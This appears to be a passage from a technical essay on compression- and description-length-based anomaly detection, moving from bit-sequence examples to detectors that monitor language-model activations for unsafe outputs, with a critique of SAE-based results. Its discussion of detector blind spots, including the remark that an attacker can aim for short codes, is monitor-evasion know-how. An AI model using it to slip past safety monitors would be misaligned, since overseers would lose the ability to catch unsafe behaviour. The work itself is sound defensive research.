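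The general compressor in that experiment was LZ78, which builds its dictionary as it reads. *Anomaly Detection for Individual Sequences with Applications in Identifying Malicious Tools* uses the same algorithm to assign probabilities to sequences, which lets it score them without assuming a statistical model of normal data.

### When an anomaly takes fewer bits

Most of these detectors look for items that compress poorly. The run of zeros in the first section already showed that an anomaly can compress well instead, and a slightly different source shows what each kind of compressor misses. Suppose normal data consist of independent symbols, with a 1 one third of the time and a 0 otherwise. The ideal code for this source spends log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, on each 1 and log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, on each 0. The table shows the average number of bits per symbol for several kinds of new data:

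| New data | Normal code | Best code for the new data | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as normal | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 1 two thirds of the time | 1.252 | 0.918 | 0.333 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1.085 | 1 | 0.085 |
| All ones | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| All zeros | 0.585 | 0 | 0.585 |

On long sequences, a general compressor that adapts to its input comes close to the values in the best-code column. Its compressed size alone can't reveal that the proportions of ones and zeros have swapped, because it needs 0.918 bits per symbol in both cases. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, use this example to argue against detectors that compare compressed sizes, since very different sources can have the same entropy. The normal code does produce a longer output after the swap, but a detector that flags only long codes still misses the run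 of zeros, and an attacker who knows this can aim for short codes.

An obvious fix is a two-sided test, which flags an item if its length under the normal code is unusually long or short. This catches every anomaly in the table, given enough symbols. But the repeating sequence 001001001... has one 1 for every two 0s, so its length is 0.918 bits per symbol, the same as normal data. This normal code ignores order, so neither threshold flags the sequence. The problem is worse when the normal data are fair coin tosses. The normal code then uses one bit for every symbol, so a million ones in a row have the same length as any other million tosses.

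### Letting another code compete

Høst-Madsen and colleagues compare the normal code with an alternative code that adapts to the item. They call an item x atypical if

L_normal(x) − L_alt(x) > 0,

so that the alternative describes x in fewer bits. The comparison would be meaningless if the analyst could choose a special code for each item for free. They therefore require that a decoder could recover x from the bits alone. L_alt has to include a signal that the code has changed, the length of the stretch it applies to, and any parameters fitted to x.

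For binary sequences these costs are easy to write down. Let n be the length of the sequence, f its share of ones, and p the normal probability of a 1. The alternative code needs about n·H(f) bits for the symbols, ½ log₂ n bits to state f, log₂ n bits to state the length, and τ bits to signal the switch. The normal code needs n·H(f) + n·D(f‖p) bits. The entropy cancels, and the sequence is atypical if

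n·D(f‖p) > τ + (3/2) log₂ n.

The left side is the excess from the table multiplied by the number of symbols, so the test responds to deviations in either direction. The natural choice for τ is minus the base-2 logarithm of how often anomalies occur, which is about 10 bits if they occur one time in a thousand. With that value, about 10 ones in a row trigger the test, compared with 30 zeros, 57 symbols from the swapped source or 260 fair coin tosses.

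This test is more conservative than a conventional significance test. Høst-Madsen and colleagues used 40,000 real coin tosses, 20,217 of them heads, as normal data for one experiment. A standard test would reject the hypothesis of a fair coin at the 5% level. But coding the tosses with the observed proportion of heads saves only about 3.4 bits, and stating that proportion takes 7.6, so the alternative code is longer overall.

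The alternative code can always write an item out uncompressed, so it doesn't have to find a pattern. This is how the method detects the fair coin tosses in the table, which have no structure but take more than one bit per symbol under the normal code. If the normal data are incompressible, only items with more structure can be atypical.

The method fails unless the alternative code's total includes the bits needed to state the stretch's length. Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that if a detector leaves out these bits and searches an endless series of fair coin tosses for atypical stretches of any length, every toss belongs to some atypical stretch with probability 1. When the bits are included, the probability that a given toss does so is below 1 for large enough τ and then falls almost in proportion to 2^(−τ). For a single sequence of n tosses, the chance of a flag is at most 2^(1−τ)/n^(3/2),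 or about two in a million when n is 100 and τ is 10. They also prove that allowing more complex alternative codes, up to a fixed number of internal states, doesn't change the rate at which this chance falls as sequences get longer, at least when normal data are fair coin tosses.

They also show by simulation why the normal code has to stay frozen. They trained a compressor on data that mostly repeats the pattern 101, then gave it data that mostly repeats 100. The frozen version needed clearly more bits than the alternative code. When the compressor could keep learning, it adapted to the new pattern so quickly that the difference almost disappeared. The gzip method has the same weakness, since a thousand copies of a letter that never occurs in the normal data add only a few bytes.

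Another way to picture the test is to compress each item twice. An ideal normal code turns a normal item into bits that look like fair coin tosses, which no compressor can be expected to shrink. If a second compressor does shrink the output, the normal code has missed some structure. Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that this procedure is approximately equivalent to their definition, though it makes the start and end of an anomaly harder to locate.

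The tests on real data are small. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained their method on human DNA, and it located inserted fragments of bacterial DNA and of HIV. When they trained it on normal heart rhythms, it located a stretch of abnormal rhythm. They show these results as individual plots, without error rates. Checking every stretch of every length was so slow that they had to shorten the inserted DNA.

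Sabeti and colleagues applied atypicality to heart rate and skin temperature data from two volunteers exposed to a cold virus, using three earlier days as normal data. They flagged several stretches for one volunteer, all while that person was shedding virus, and none for the other, who had a mild infection. *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation* (Sabeti, Song and Hero, 2021) reports a similar demonstration on skin temperature, using codes for real-valued data. The criterion printed in that paper has the two code lengths in the wrong order, so implementations should use the definition above.

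Høst-Madsen and colleagues say that atypicality ideally has no false alarms, because it is a property of the data and not a guess about their cause. A casino, for example, would want to investigate a long winning streak even if it turned out to be luck. That may be reasonable when the aim is to discover interesting data, but for a monitor, a normal item that happens to be atypical is still a false positive that someone has to spend time on.

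### Randomness deficiency

Atypicality depends on which alternative code the analyst picks. The theoretical ideal is the shortest program that produces the item. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, use this to define the randomness deficiency of x under a distribution P:

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P),

where K(x|P) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x for a program that already has a description of P. This is the atypicality score with the best possible alternative code. K can't be computed, but every practical alternative code gives a lower bound on δ, up to a constant. In exchange, randomness deficiency is universal. Among tests that an algorithm can approximate from below and that obey a certain limit on false positives, none can exceed it by more than a constant.

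The limit on false positives follows from Kraft's inequality in one line. Let s(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L_alt(x) be the score with any prefix-free alternative code that the analyst fixes in advance. The average of 2^s(x) over normal data is

Σ P(x) × 2^s(x) = Σ 2^(−L_alt(x)) ≤ 1.

If a positive quantity averages at most 1, it reaches 2^k or more at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the time. So at most one normal item in 1,024 scores 10 bits or more, and at most one in about a million scores 20 or more. This bound holds for any data and any alternative code, but only if P is the distribution of the normal data. A fitted normal code can use too many bits on ordinary items, and then the bound no longer applies, so an operator with a fitted code has to set the threshold on normal data kept out of the fitting. For the two volunteers, Sabeti and colleagues scored held-out parts of the baseline and set the threshold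 at the 99th percentile.

Randomness deficiency can flag even the most probable value of a distribution. Suppose we record values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in steps of about a millionth. A code based on this distribution uses 21.3 bits for 0, fewer than for any other value, and about 24.2 bits for a value near 2. But 0 can also be described in only a few bits, while most values near 2 can't be described in fewer than 20. The value 0 therefore has a deficiency of nearly 20 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues give a practical example in which a broken connection makes every sensor report the same idle value.

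They also address an apparent contradiction. Akoglu and colleagues, like Noble and Cook, look for items that take more bits than usual, whereas randomness deficiency seems to flag items that take fewer. In their example, each symbol of a string is independently a 1 with a probability p below one half. A string whose shortest description is unusually long must contain more ones than expected, because strings with few ones are all easy to describe. The extra ones lengthen the shortest description, but they lengthen the normal code by more. For the source with p = 1/3, switching to fair coin tosses raises the shortest description from 0.918 to about 1 bit per symbol and the normal code from 0.918 to 1.085, so the difference between them, which is the deficiency, grows by 0.085. Strings with too few ones have a short shortest description and a short normal code, but the normal code is again longer.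 In general, the deficiency of a string of m symbols with a share f of ones is at least m·D(f‖p), minus a term that grows only with log m.

So an unusually long code and an unusually short code can both indicate an anomaly, and the difference between a string's lengths under the two codes measures it. This resolves the contradiction for strings of independent symbols. A long code is not always suspicious, because a rare but legitimate item can be long under every code, and then the difference is small.

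Ebtekar and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the anomaly is a relationship that compresses too well. They generated four numbers in a chain, each equal to the previous one plus random noise with ten digits. In each run they picked one number and set all but one digit of its noise to zero. That number then shared nearly all its digits with the one before it, although it looked ordinary by itself. To find it, they used a Lempel–Ziv compressor to measure how much each number added to the compressed size of its predecessor, and chose the number that added the least. They identified the right number in all 100 runs. A detector that looked for poor compression would have ranked that number as the least suspicious of the four.

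### The same failure on images

Researchers who used neural networks as the normal code had this problem on a larger scale. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether image models give low likelihood to unfamiliar images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers are simpler images, so this is the entropy effect that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe.

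Nalisnick and colleagues then proposed a two-sided test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It flags a batch of images if their average code length is too far from the normal average in either direction. It misses foreign images whose average code length is close to normal.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues chose a different correction in 2020, in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They compress each image with an ordinary lossless compressor, such as PNG, and compute

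S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where p(x) is the likelihood under the image model and L(x) is the compressed size in bits. The first term is the length under the normal code and L(x) is the length under an alternative code, so S(x) is the atypicality score without the header. For images of the same size, the header would add the same number of bits to every L(x) and leave the ranking unchanged. It would matter if a detector compared items of different lengths, or searched for anomalous regions within an item.

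The correction is only as good as the alternative code. Write p̂ for the image model, and a for the distribution that corresponds to the general compressor. On average, the scores of foreign images from q exceed those of normal images from p by

[D(q‖p̂) − D(p‖p̂)] − [D(q‖a) − D(p‖a)].

This is the image model's extra misfit on foreign images minus the compressor's extra misfit on the same images. If PNG fits the foreign images worse than the normal ones, the subtraction hides part of the anomaly. The two-symbol source is an extreme case. An alternative code that only counts ones and zeros uses 0.918 bits per symbol on 001001001..., the same as the normal code, so the difference is zero and doesn't reveal the pattern.

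The correction also helps little when the foreign images are about as complex as the normal ones. L(x) is then roughly the same for both groups, so the ranking depends on the image model alone, as it did without the correction.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues later looked for the cause inside the model. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), they argued that simple foreign images can lie in regions where the probability density is very high but the volume is tiny. The total probability of such a region is close to zero, which explains why the models almost never generate these images. Their detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in locally. It gets both from the trained model, so it needs no separate compressor. Training a better image model wouldn't be enough, because the entropy difference in Kim and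 Yoon's formula would remain.

Designing a detector for activations involves the same choice. Images have well-tested general compressors, such as PNG, that make a reasonable alternative code, but activations have no obvious equivalent.

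## Turning an activation into a number of bits

Krimp and gzip encode symbols, but activations consist of real numbers, and writing out a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits. Computing a code length for an activation therefore requires choosing a precision as well as a distribution.

### Choosing a precision

Quantisation divides the range of each coordinate into steps of width Δ and records only the step that a value falls into. If the steps are small compared with the spread of the data, a distribution with density f gives the cell around x a probability of about f(x) × Δ^d, where d is the number of coordinates. The code length is then

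L(x) = −log₂ f(x) − d·log₂ Δ.

Halving Δ adds one bit per coordinate, or 4,096 bits for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Every activation gains the same number of bits, so their ranking doesn't change. Only the differences between activations' totals are therefore informative.

The formula fails when the steps are too coarse. Suppose a coordinate normally stays within 0.01 of zero, and the steps are 1 wide, so that values are rounded to the nearest whole number. A value of 0.1 is then highly unusual, but it rounds to zero like the normal values.

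Using one Δ for all coordinates also makes the code depend on the scale of each neuron, which is partly arbitrary. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta, 2024) uses this kind of rescaling to argue that two networks can compute the same function with completely different activations. A score based on plain distance could rank the same inputs differently in the two networks.

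Rounding loses information, so a code has both a rate (the number of bits) and a distortion (the error that remains). With steps of width Δ, the average squared error per coordinate is about Δ²/12, and each extra bit per coordinate cuts it to a quarter. A detector can fix the rate and measure the error, for example by passing every activation through the same narrow bottleneck and using the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Or it can fix the error and count the bits each activation needs. If both vary, either one alone can be misleading, because an activation may have an ordinary error only because it took far more bits than usual.

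### A Gaussian code

The simplest distribution to fit to normal activations is a multivariate Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Its density is

f(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) e^(−M²/2), with M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Putting this density into the formula for L(x) gives

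L(x) = ½ log₂(e) · M² + ½ log₂((2π)^d |Σ|) − d·log₂ Δ.

Only the first term depends on x, so ranking activations by Mahalanobis distance gives the same order as ranking them by Gaussian code length. Each unit of M² adds about 0.72 bits. The ranking doesn't depend on Δ. Rescaling the neurons doesn't affect it either, because the covariance changes along with the activations.

The use of this distance on neural networks goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fitted one Gaussian to each class of an image classifier, with the same covariance for all classes, and scored an input by its distance to the closest class mean. This is the score that Cheney and Berrada use for mixtures, with the same number of bits for naming each class. Distance is equivalent to code length only when the covariance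 is shared. If each class or cluster has its own, the term with |Σ| differs between them and has to stay in the score. Estimating separate covariances also takes plenty of data, and Chen and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when clusters are small.

If activations of 4,096 numbers followed the fitted Gaussian, M² would average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. The first term would then average about 2,955 bits, with a standard deviation of about 65. A shift of ten standard deviations along a single direction adds only about 72 bits on average, which is barely more than that ordinary variation. So the Gaussian code is better at detecting many small deviations than a single large one. An activation exactly at the mean would have the shortest possible code, 45 standard deviations below the average length. Like the run of zeros, it would be unusual because its code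 is so short, and a two-sided threshold would detect it.

In practice the deviations that matter are often in directions where normal data hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write M² as a sum over principal components, the independent directions of variation:

M² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the activation's coordinate along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of normal data in that direction. Each direction contributes the same number of bits on average, however small its variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a classifier for CIFAR-10 images, with photographs of house numbers as anomalies. The nine directions with the most variance, which account for about 70% of it, gave an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 gave 0.941, about the same as all 512 together (0.939).

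The classifier makes little use of these low-variance directions. In a separate test that left the class means in the data, Kamoi and Kobayashi predicted the classes with 94.1% accuracy from the first nine components, the same as from all 512. Accuracy from the other 503 was only 20.5%. A compressor designed to preserve the information the network uses for its task may therefore discard the information a detector needs. Coarse quantisation may discard it too.

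Real activations are not Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors to large variations in the length of the activation vectors, which the Gaussian doesn't fit. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection in tests on 44 image models. However, the detector then can't detect an anomaly that differs only in length.

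A Gaussian can also provide the simple alternative code that activations otherwise lack. The analyst fits a second Gaussian to much broader data and subtracts its code length from that of the normal code. If both codes use the same Δ, the precision term cancels. The relative Mahalanobis distance works roughly this way, by subtracting the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tests both the relative and plain distances on eight sets of foreign images. On one network, the relative distance reached an average AUROC of 0.856, against 0.740 for the plain distance, but on another the two were about equal (0.890 and 0.894).

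### Keeping only the main directions

Another approach keeps the k principal components with the most variance and rebuilds each activation from its coordinates along them. The anomaly score is the size of the residual, the difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. Every activation is stored as k numbers, so at a given precision the number of bits is fixed and the score measures the error.

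The residual does not depend on where an activation lies within the kept directions. Suppose normal data have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the detector keeps only the first. An activation at (60, 0) has no residual, although it is six standard deviations from the mean and takes 26 more bits to encode than the mean under the Gaussian code. An activation at (0, 4) takes only 11.5 more bits than the mean but has a residual of 4, so the residual wrongly ranks it as the more unusual of the two. In general, the detector misses anomalies that combine the kept directions in unusual amounts or combinations, because they leave no residual.

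Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, ran into this with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept 1,000 directions and tested four sets of foreign images:

| Foreign images | Average residual | AUROC, residual alone | AUROC, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.893 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.915 |
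| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| Texture (surfaces and patterns) | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.989 |

The smaller the average residual, the worse the residual detected the images. ViM makes up for some of this with the classifier's logits lᵢ, the raw scores it gives to each class. Its ranking is that of

α × residual − ln Σ e^(lᵢ),

where α scales the residual so that it is on average as large as the highest logit. An input looks unusual if its residual is large or if no class gets a high score. On the species photographs this recovers much of the loss, although a detector that used only the output probabilities did better still, at 0.930.

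How well the residual works depends as much on the network as on the images. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of images, the residual alone reached 0.986 on the same species photographs. ViM's correction doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose logits rank possible next tokens instead of classes. Encoding the kept coordinates too is a more general remedy, because unusual positions inside the subspace then take more bits.

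### Coding with a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds it. Unlike principal components, the entries in use change from one activation to the next. A complete code has to describe three things:

L(x) = L(which entries are active) + L(their sizes) + L(residual).

Some of the SAEs in Chen and colleagues' paper represent activations of 4,096 numbers using 16,384 entries, about 100 of which are active at a time. Identifying one entry takes 14 bits, so listing 100 takes 1,400 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Naming the 100 active entries therefore takes about 875 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 entries out of 16,384. Naming 150 takes about 1,226 bits. Stating how many are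 active adds at most about 14 bits.

This code treats all sets of the same size as equally likely, so 100 common entries take as many bits as 100 rare ones. A better code uses pⱼ, the share of normal activations in which entry j is active. Each active entry takes −log₂ pⱼ bits and each inactive one takes −log₂(1 − pⱼ). An entry active in one of ten normal activations takes 3.3 bits, and one active in one of 10,000 takes 13.3. Common entries in a strange combination would still look normal, because the code treats the entries as independent. The active entries form a set of items, so a Krimp dictionary could in principle capture such combinations. But with 100 items in each record, the list of candidate patterns would be enormous.

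The sizes of the active entries are real numbers, so they again need a precision. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) set a tolerance for the reconstruction error and train several SAEs that meet it. For each SAE, they round the sizes as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They then compute the entropy of each entry's rounded sizes, with zero as one of the possible values, and add up the entropies to get a number of bits. They choose the SAE with the smallest total. They leave out the bits for the dictionary, which hardly matter once there is enough data.

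They also give a quick upper bound for a dictionary with D entries, k of which are active, at B bits per size:

L ≤ k·(B + log₂ D).

One SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, has 25,000 entries with 65 active. At 7 bits per size, the bound is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision. Greater sparsity doesn't always lower the bound. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. Identifying that entry takes about 2,000 bits, and adding its size brings the bound to about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them, but both figures are higher than 1,405.

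In an experiment on handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had dictionary entries that looked like pen strokes. Wider, sparser dictionaries had entries that resembled whole training digits, and narrower ones had small fragments. The pen strokes are the usual MDL compromise between memorising the data and describing them piece by piece.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose an SAE, not to score individual activations. To score an activation, we would replace the average number of bits for each entry with the number this activation takes, then add the bits needed to encode the residual. Omitting the residual matters little when comparing SAEs with about the same average error, but a single anomalous activation can have an error far above the average.

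The residual can also take a lot of bits. The GPT-2 dictionary explains 93% of the variance. If the other 7% were Gaussian and spread evenly over the 768 coordinates, encoding the residual well enough to reduce the unexplained variance to 1% would take ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.4 bits, per coordinate. The total is about 1,080 bits, nearly as many as the sparse part.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

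Detectors based on autoencoders often use only the reconstruction error, which corresponds to L(residual) alone. Suppose two activations have the same error, but one has 100 active entries and the other has 150. With 16,384 entries in total and 7 bits per size, the second takes 351 more bits to identify the active entries and 350 more to record their sizes. The reconstruction error doesn't reflect this 701-bit difference. Under a Gaussian code for a residual of 4,096 numbers, the squared error would have to rise about 24% above its normal level to add 701 bits.

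This can happen only in SAEs that let the number of active entries vary. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one such type, JumpReLU, on the Qwen3 language models. In a TopK SAE the number is fixed, so an activation that would need more entries gets a larger error. The error is then closer to a full description length, but it still doesn't reflect whether the active entries are rare or have unusual sizes.

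Error can also be measured in different ways. Experiments by He and colleagues measured it both as a distance and by how much the model's predictions worsened when the rebuilt activations were put back into it. Doubling the target number of active entries from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained, but it generally improved the predictions. Distance therefore misses some errors that affect the model's predictions. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set using either measure.

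A full bit count would not necessarily detect more anomalies. If the number of active entries varies by 20 between ordinary tokens, the code length varies by nearly 290 bits from that alone, which could hide an anomaly that shows up only as a slightly larger residual. An analyst should therefore look at the three parts separately as well as their sum.

### Layers, tokens and running cost

The steps above apply to a single activation, but a model computes one per layer and token. Chen and colleagues used a middle-to-late layer of each model, such as layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. They reasoned that features relevant to safety have emerged by then, but the activation does not yet represent only the choice of the next word. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares detectors fitted to the residual stream, to the outputs of individual blocks inside a layer, and to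 SAE entries.

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that no single layer is best. Karmacharya and colleagues found that textures and corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers, while some other foreign images stood out most in the last. Combining layers can greatly improve detection. At a 5% false-positive rate, Lee and colleagues caught 54.5% of foreign images using only the last layer of one classifier and 91.5% using a weighted combination of layers, though they learned the weights from labelled validation examples. Combining layers can also worsen detection. When Wang and colleagues added lower layers to a Mahalanobis detector on their ImageNet classifier, its average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56.

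Adding up the bits from all layers would count the same information many times, because activations at neighbouring layers of the residual stream share much of their content. A proper code would instead encode the first layer's activation, then each later one given the one before it.

A similar choice is which tokens' activations to encode. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses the final input token, on the grounds that attention gathers information from the whole input there. Averaging the activations over all tokens dilutes a brief anomaly, since one strange token in a thousand moves the average by only a thousandth of its deviation. Encoding each token separately and averaging the bits has the same problem. Taking the highest score of any token avoids it but gives every token a chance to raise a false alarm.

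Measuring one layer adds little computation. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications per token, and finding the active entries in an SAE with 16,384 entries takes about 67 million. A model with 8 billion parameters uses roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so these add about 0.2% and 0.8%. An SAE on each of 32 layers would add about 27%. Training the SAEs takes further computation, for which He and colleagues used 14 data-centre GPUs.

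### How close existing detectors come

A brief literature search found no study that scores a language model's activations by a full bit count covering the active entries, their sizes and the residual. Code lengths for text are easier to find. For example, *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) scores simulated records of employees' computer activity by their average code length per token (the mean of −log p) under a language model fine-tuned on harmless records.

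The closest match for activations is Shaheen and Mendelson's method for detecting requests outside a language model's assigned subject (*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, 2026). They average the SAE entries over all tokens, which gave a steadier signal than the last token, and drop entries that are active in too many kinds of text. They keep the ten strongest remaining entries at each layer and ignore their sizes. From normal texts they estimate p(j|i), the probability of entry j at one layer given entry i at the layer before, adding the usual small count for unseen pairs. The anomaly score is the average of −log p(j|i) over all pairs of active entries in neighbouring layers.

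This accounts for the dependence between layers, but it leaves out the sizes and the residual. It also averages over all 100 pairs between two layers instead of encoding each of the ten new entries once, so the score is not the length of any message from which a decoder could recover those entries.

Chen and colleagues use two scores that cover complementary parts of the code. One is the reconstruction error of an SAE adapted to the nearest cluster of safe examples. The other sums how far the sizes of frequently used entries are from the cluster's average. This sum is proportional to a code length, apart from a constant, if the sizes follow a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with heavier tails than a Gaussian) with the same spread for every entry. Converting both scores to bits under a single SAE and adding them would come close to a full description length.

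## Sparse dictionaries tested on image classifiers and language models

Chen and colleagues use two SAE scores that each correspond to part of a description length, so their experiments give some idea of how well such scores detect unsafe behaviour in language models. They tested Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-oss 20B, Gemma 4 26B and the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

The dataset for each model contains about 206,000 safe examples and 314,000 unsafe ones, each represented by the activation at the last token of the model's response. The unsafe examples come from three benchmarks: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks from eight attack methods). The safe examples cover mathematics, coding, exam questions and general instructions, and include harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They also include the model's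 refusals of HarmBench attacks, so failed attacks count as normal.

### Clusters, masks and two scores

Each safe example activates only a small share of the SAE's 16,384 entries, but different examples activate different ones, so the safe data as a whole use thousands. Chen and colleagues' central assumption is local sparsity, which means that examples close to one another share most of their active entries. More precisely, the safe examples within some fixed distance of an example together activate, on average, far fewer entries than the dictionary contains. In one illustration, they keep 200 entries for each cluster of examples, and all the clusters together use about 3,000.

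If the assumption holds, a detector can compare a new example with its neighbourhood using only a few hundred entries. Both of Chen and colleagues' methods train an SAE on safe activations and cluster the safe examples with k-means. They then choose a mask (the set of entries to keep) and assign each new example to the cluster with the nearest centre.

The first method uses one mask for all clusters, which keeps the k entries most often active in the safe data. The best k ranged from 25 on Gemma to 400 on Llama and Qwen3. The anomaly score is the distance to the cluster centre, Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ| over the kept entries, where zⱼ is the size of entry j and μⱼ is its average in the cluster.

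The second method learns a separate mask for each cluster to select a small set of entries that still reconstructs the cluster's activations well. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the SAE's weights for each cluster. The anomaly score is the size of the residual after it is rescaled to give less weight to directions in which residuals normally vary a lot. This rescaling brings the score closer to the residual's code length under a Gaussian.

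The centre distance has no comparable correction for how widely each cluster spreads. On Llama, the threshold that flags 5% of all safe examples flags none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and more than half in seven others. A proper code length would include each cluster's spread, which should make these rates somewhat more even.

### Results on six language models

Averaging the figures that Chen and colleagues report for the five larger models gives:

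| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false positives | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% | 91–96% |
| SAE residual | 0.909 | 62% | 45–72% |
| Distance to SAE cluster centre | 0.904 | 47% | 26–68% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% | 38–73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% | 41–64% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% | 19–69% |
| CVDD | 0.692 | 38% | 35–43% |
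| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% | 2–12% |

The one-class SVM, like SVDD, draws a boundary around the normal data. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map normal data close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as its score. CVDD does the same with several points.

The SAE residual has the highest average AUROC of the unsupervised detectors, but it leads the Gaussian mixture, which needs no SAE, by only 0.006. Among these detectors, the centre distance has the highest AUROC on Ministral and Llama, the mixture on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and the residual on Gemma. The false positive rates were measured on safe examples from the same sources as the training data, and they can be far higher on new harmless topics.

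Deep SVDD did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a single compressed representation for all the data. Another likely reason is that its final training objective doesn't reward keeping information. A network can bring normal examples together by discarding whatever distinguishes them, and unsafe examples may then end up close to them too. An SAE has to reconstruct the activation, which limits how much it can discard.

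The supervised probe was trained on labelled examples of the same three kinds of unsafe data used to test it. Its AUROC ranges from 0.972 to 0.993 on the larger models and reaches 0.982 even on Qwen2 1.5B, where no unsupervised detector exceeds 0.794. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor unsupervised results on that model to the quality of its representations, but the probe's success means that the activations contain the information needed to detect unsafe examples. More likely, the unsafe examples differ from the safe ones in a direction that the probe can learn from labels, but by less than the safe examples differ among themselves. A better compressor would not necessarily fix this.

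The comparison also favours the probe because it doesn't test new kinds of harm, and the main argument for unsupervised detection is that these will appear. A fairer test would train the probe on two of the unsafe categories and measure how well it detects the third.

The unsupervised results are also somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples. For instance, adjusting the SAE's weights for each cluster raised the residual score's AUROC by 0.096 on Llama but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss, so they turned the adjustment off for GPT-oss. An operator without unsafe examples couldn't have known to do this. The residual score's average AUROC across the five larger models falls from 0.909 to 0.889 if the adjustment is on for all of them, which is below both the Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance, and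 to about 0.858 if it is off for all of them.

The centre distance is also sensitive to its settings. On Ministral, its AUROC is 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100, which Chen and colleagues can't explain. On Llama, moving from layer 25 to layer 24 lowered its AUROC on HarmBench from 0.956 to 0.799. Chen and colleagues had not used AUROC to choose the layer, but at layer 24 they kept the other settings they had chosen for layer 25.

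The SAE may also have been trained on some of the test data. Chen and colleagues held out a fifth of the safe examples to test the detectors, but they report training the SAE on about 206,000 examples, which is the whole pool. If that included the held-out fifth, the SAE would rebuild those examples better than new ones, and the residual score would look better than it should.

### Does local sparsity explain the results?

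Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector on these activations has to exploit local sparsity, whether by design or not. Their tests of the mask only partly support this. Without a mask, and with the number of clusters that works best in that case, the centre distance has an average AUROC of 0.860 on the five larger models. The mask raises this to 0.904, but almost all of the gain comes from GPT-oss (0.781 to 0.900) and Gemma (0.766 to 0.856). On the other three models, it changes the AUROC by at most 0.010.

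That mask is also the same for every cluster. When they instead kept the entries most often active within each cluster, which is closer to the idea of local sparsity, the average AUROC fell to 0.790. The residual score uses separate masks successfully, but those masks are learned differently and the score measures something else.

They also measured the effective dimension of the safe data, defined as the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance:

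| Model | All SAE entries | Shared mask | Separate masks (median cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

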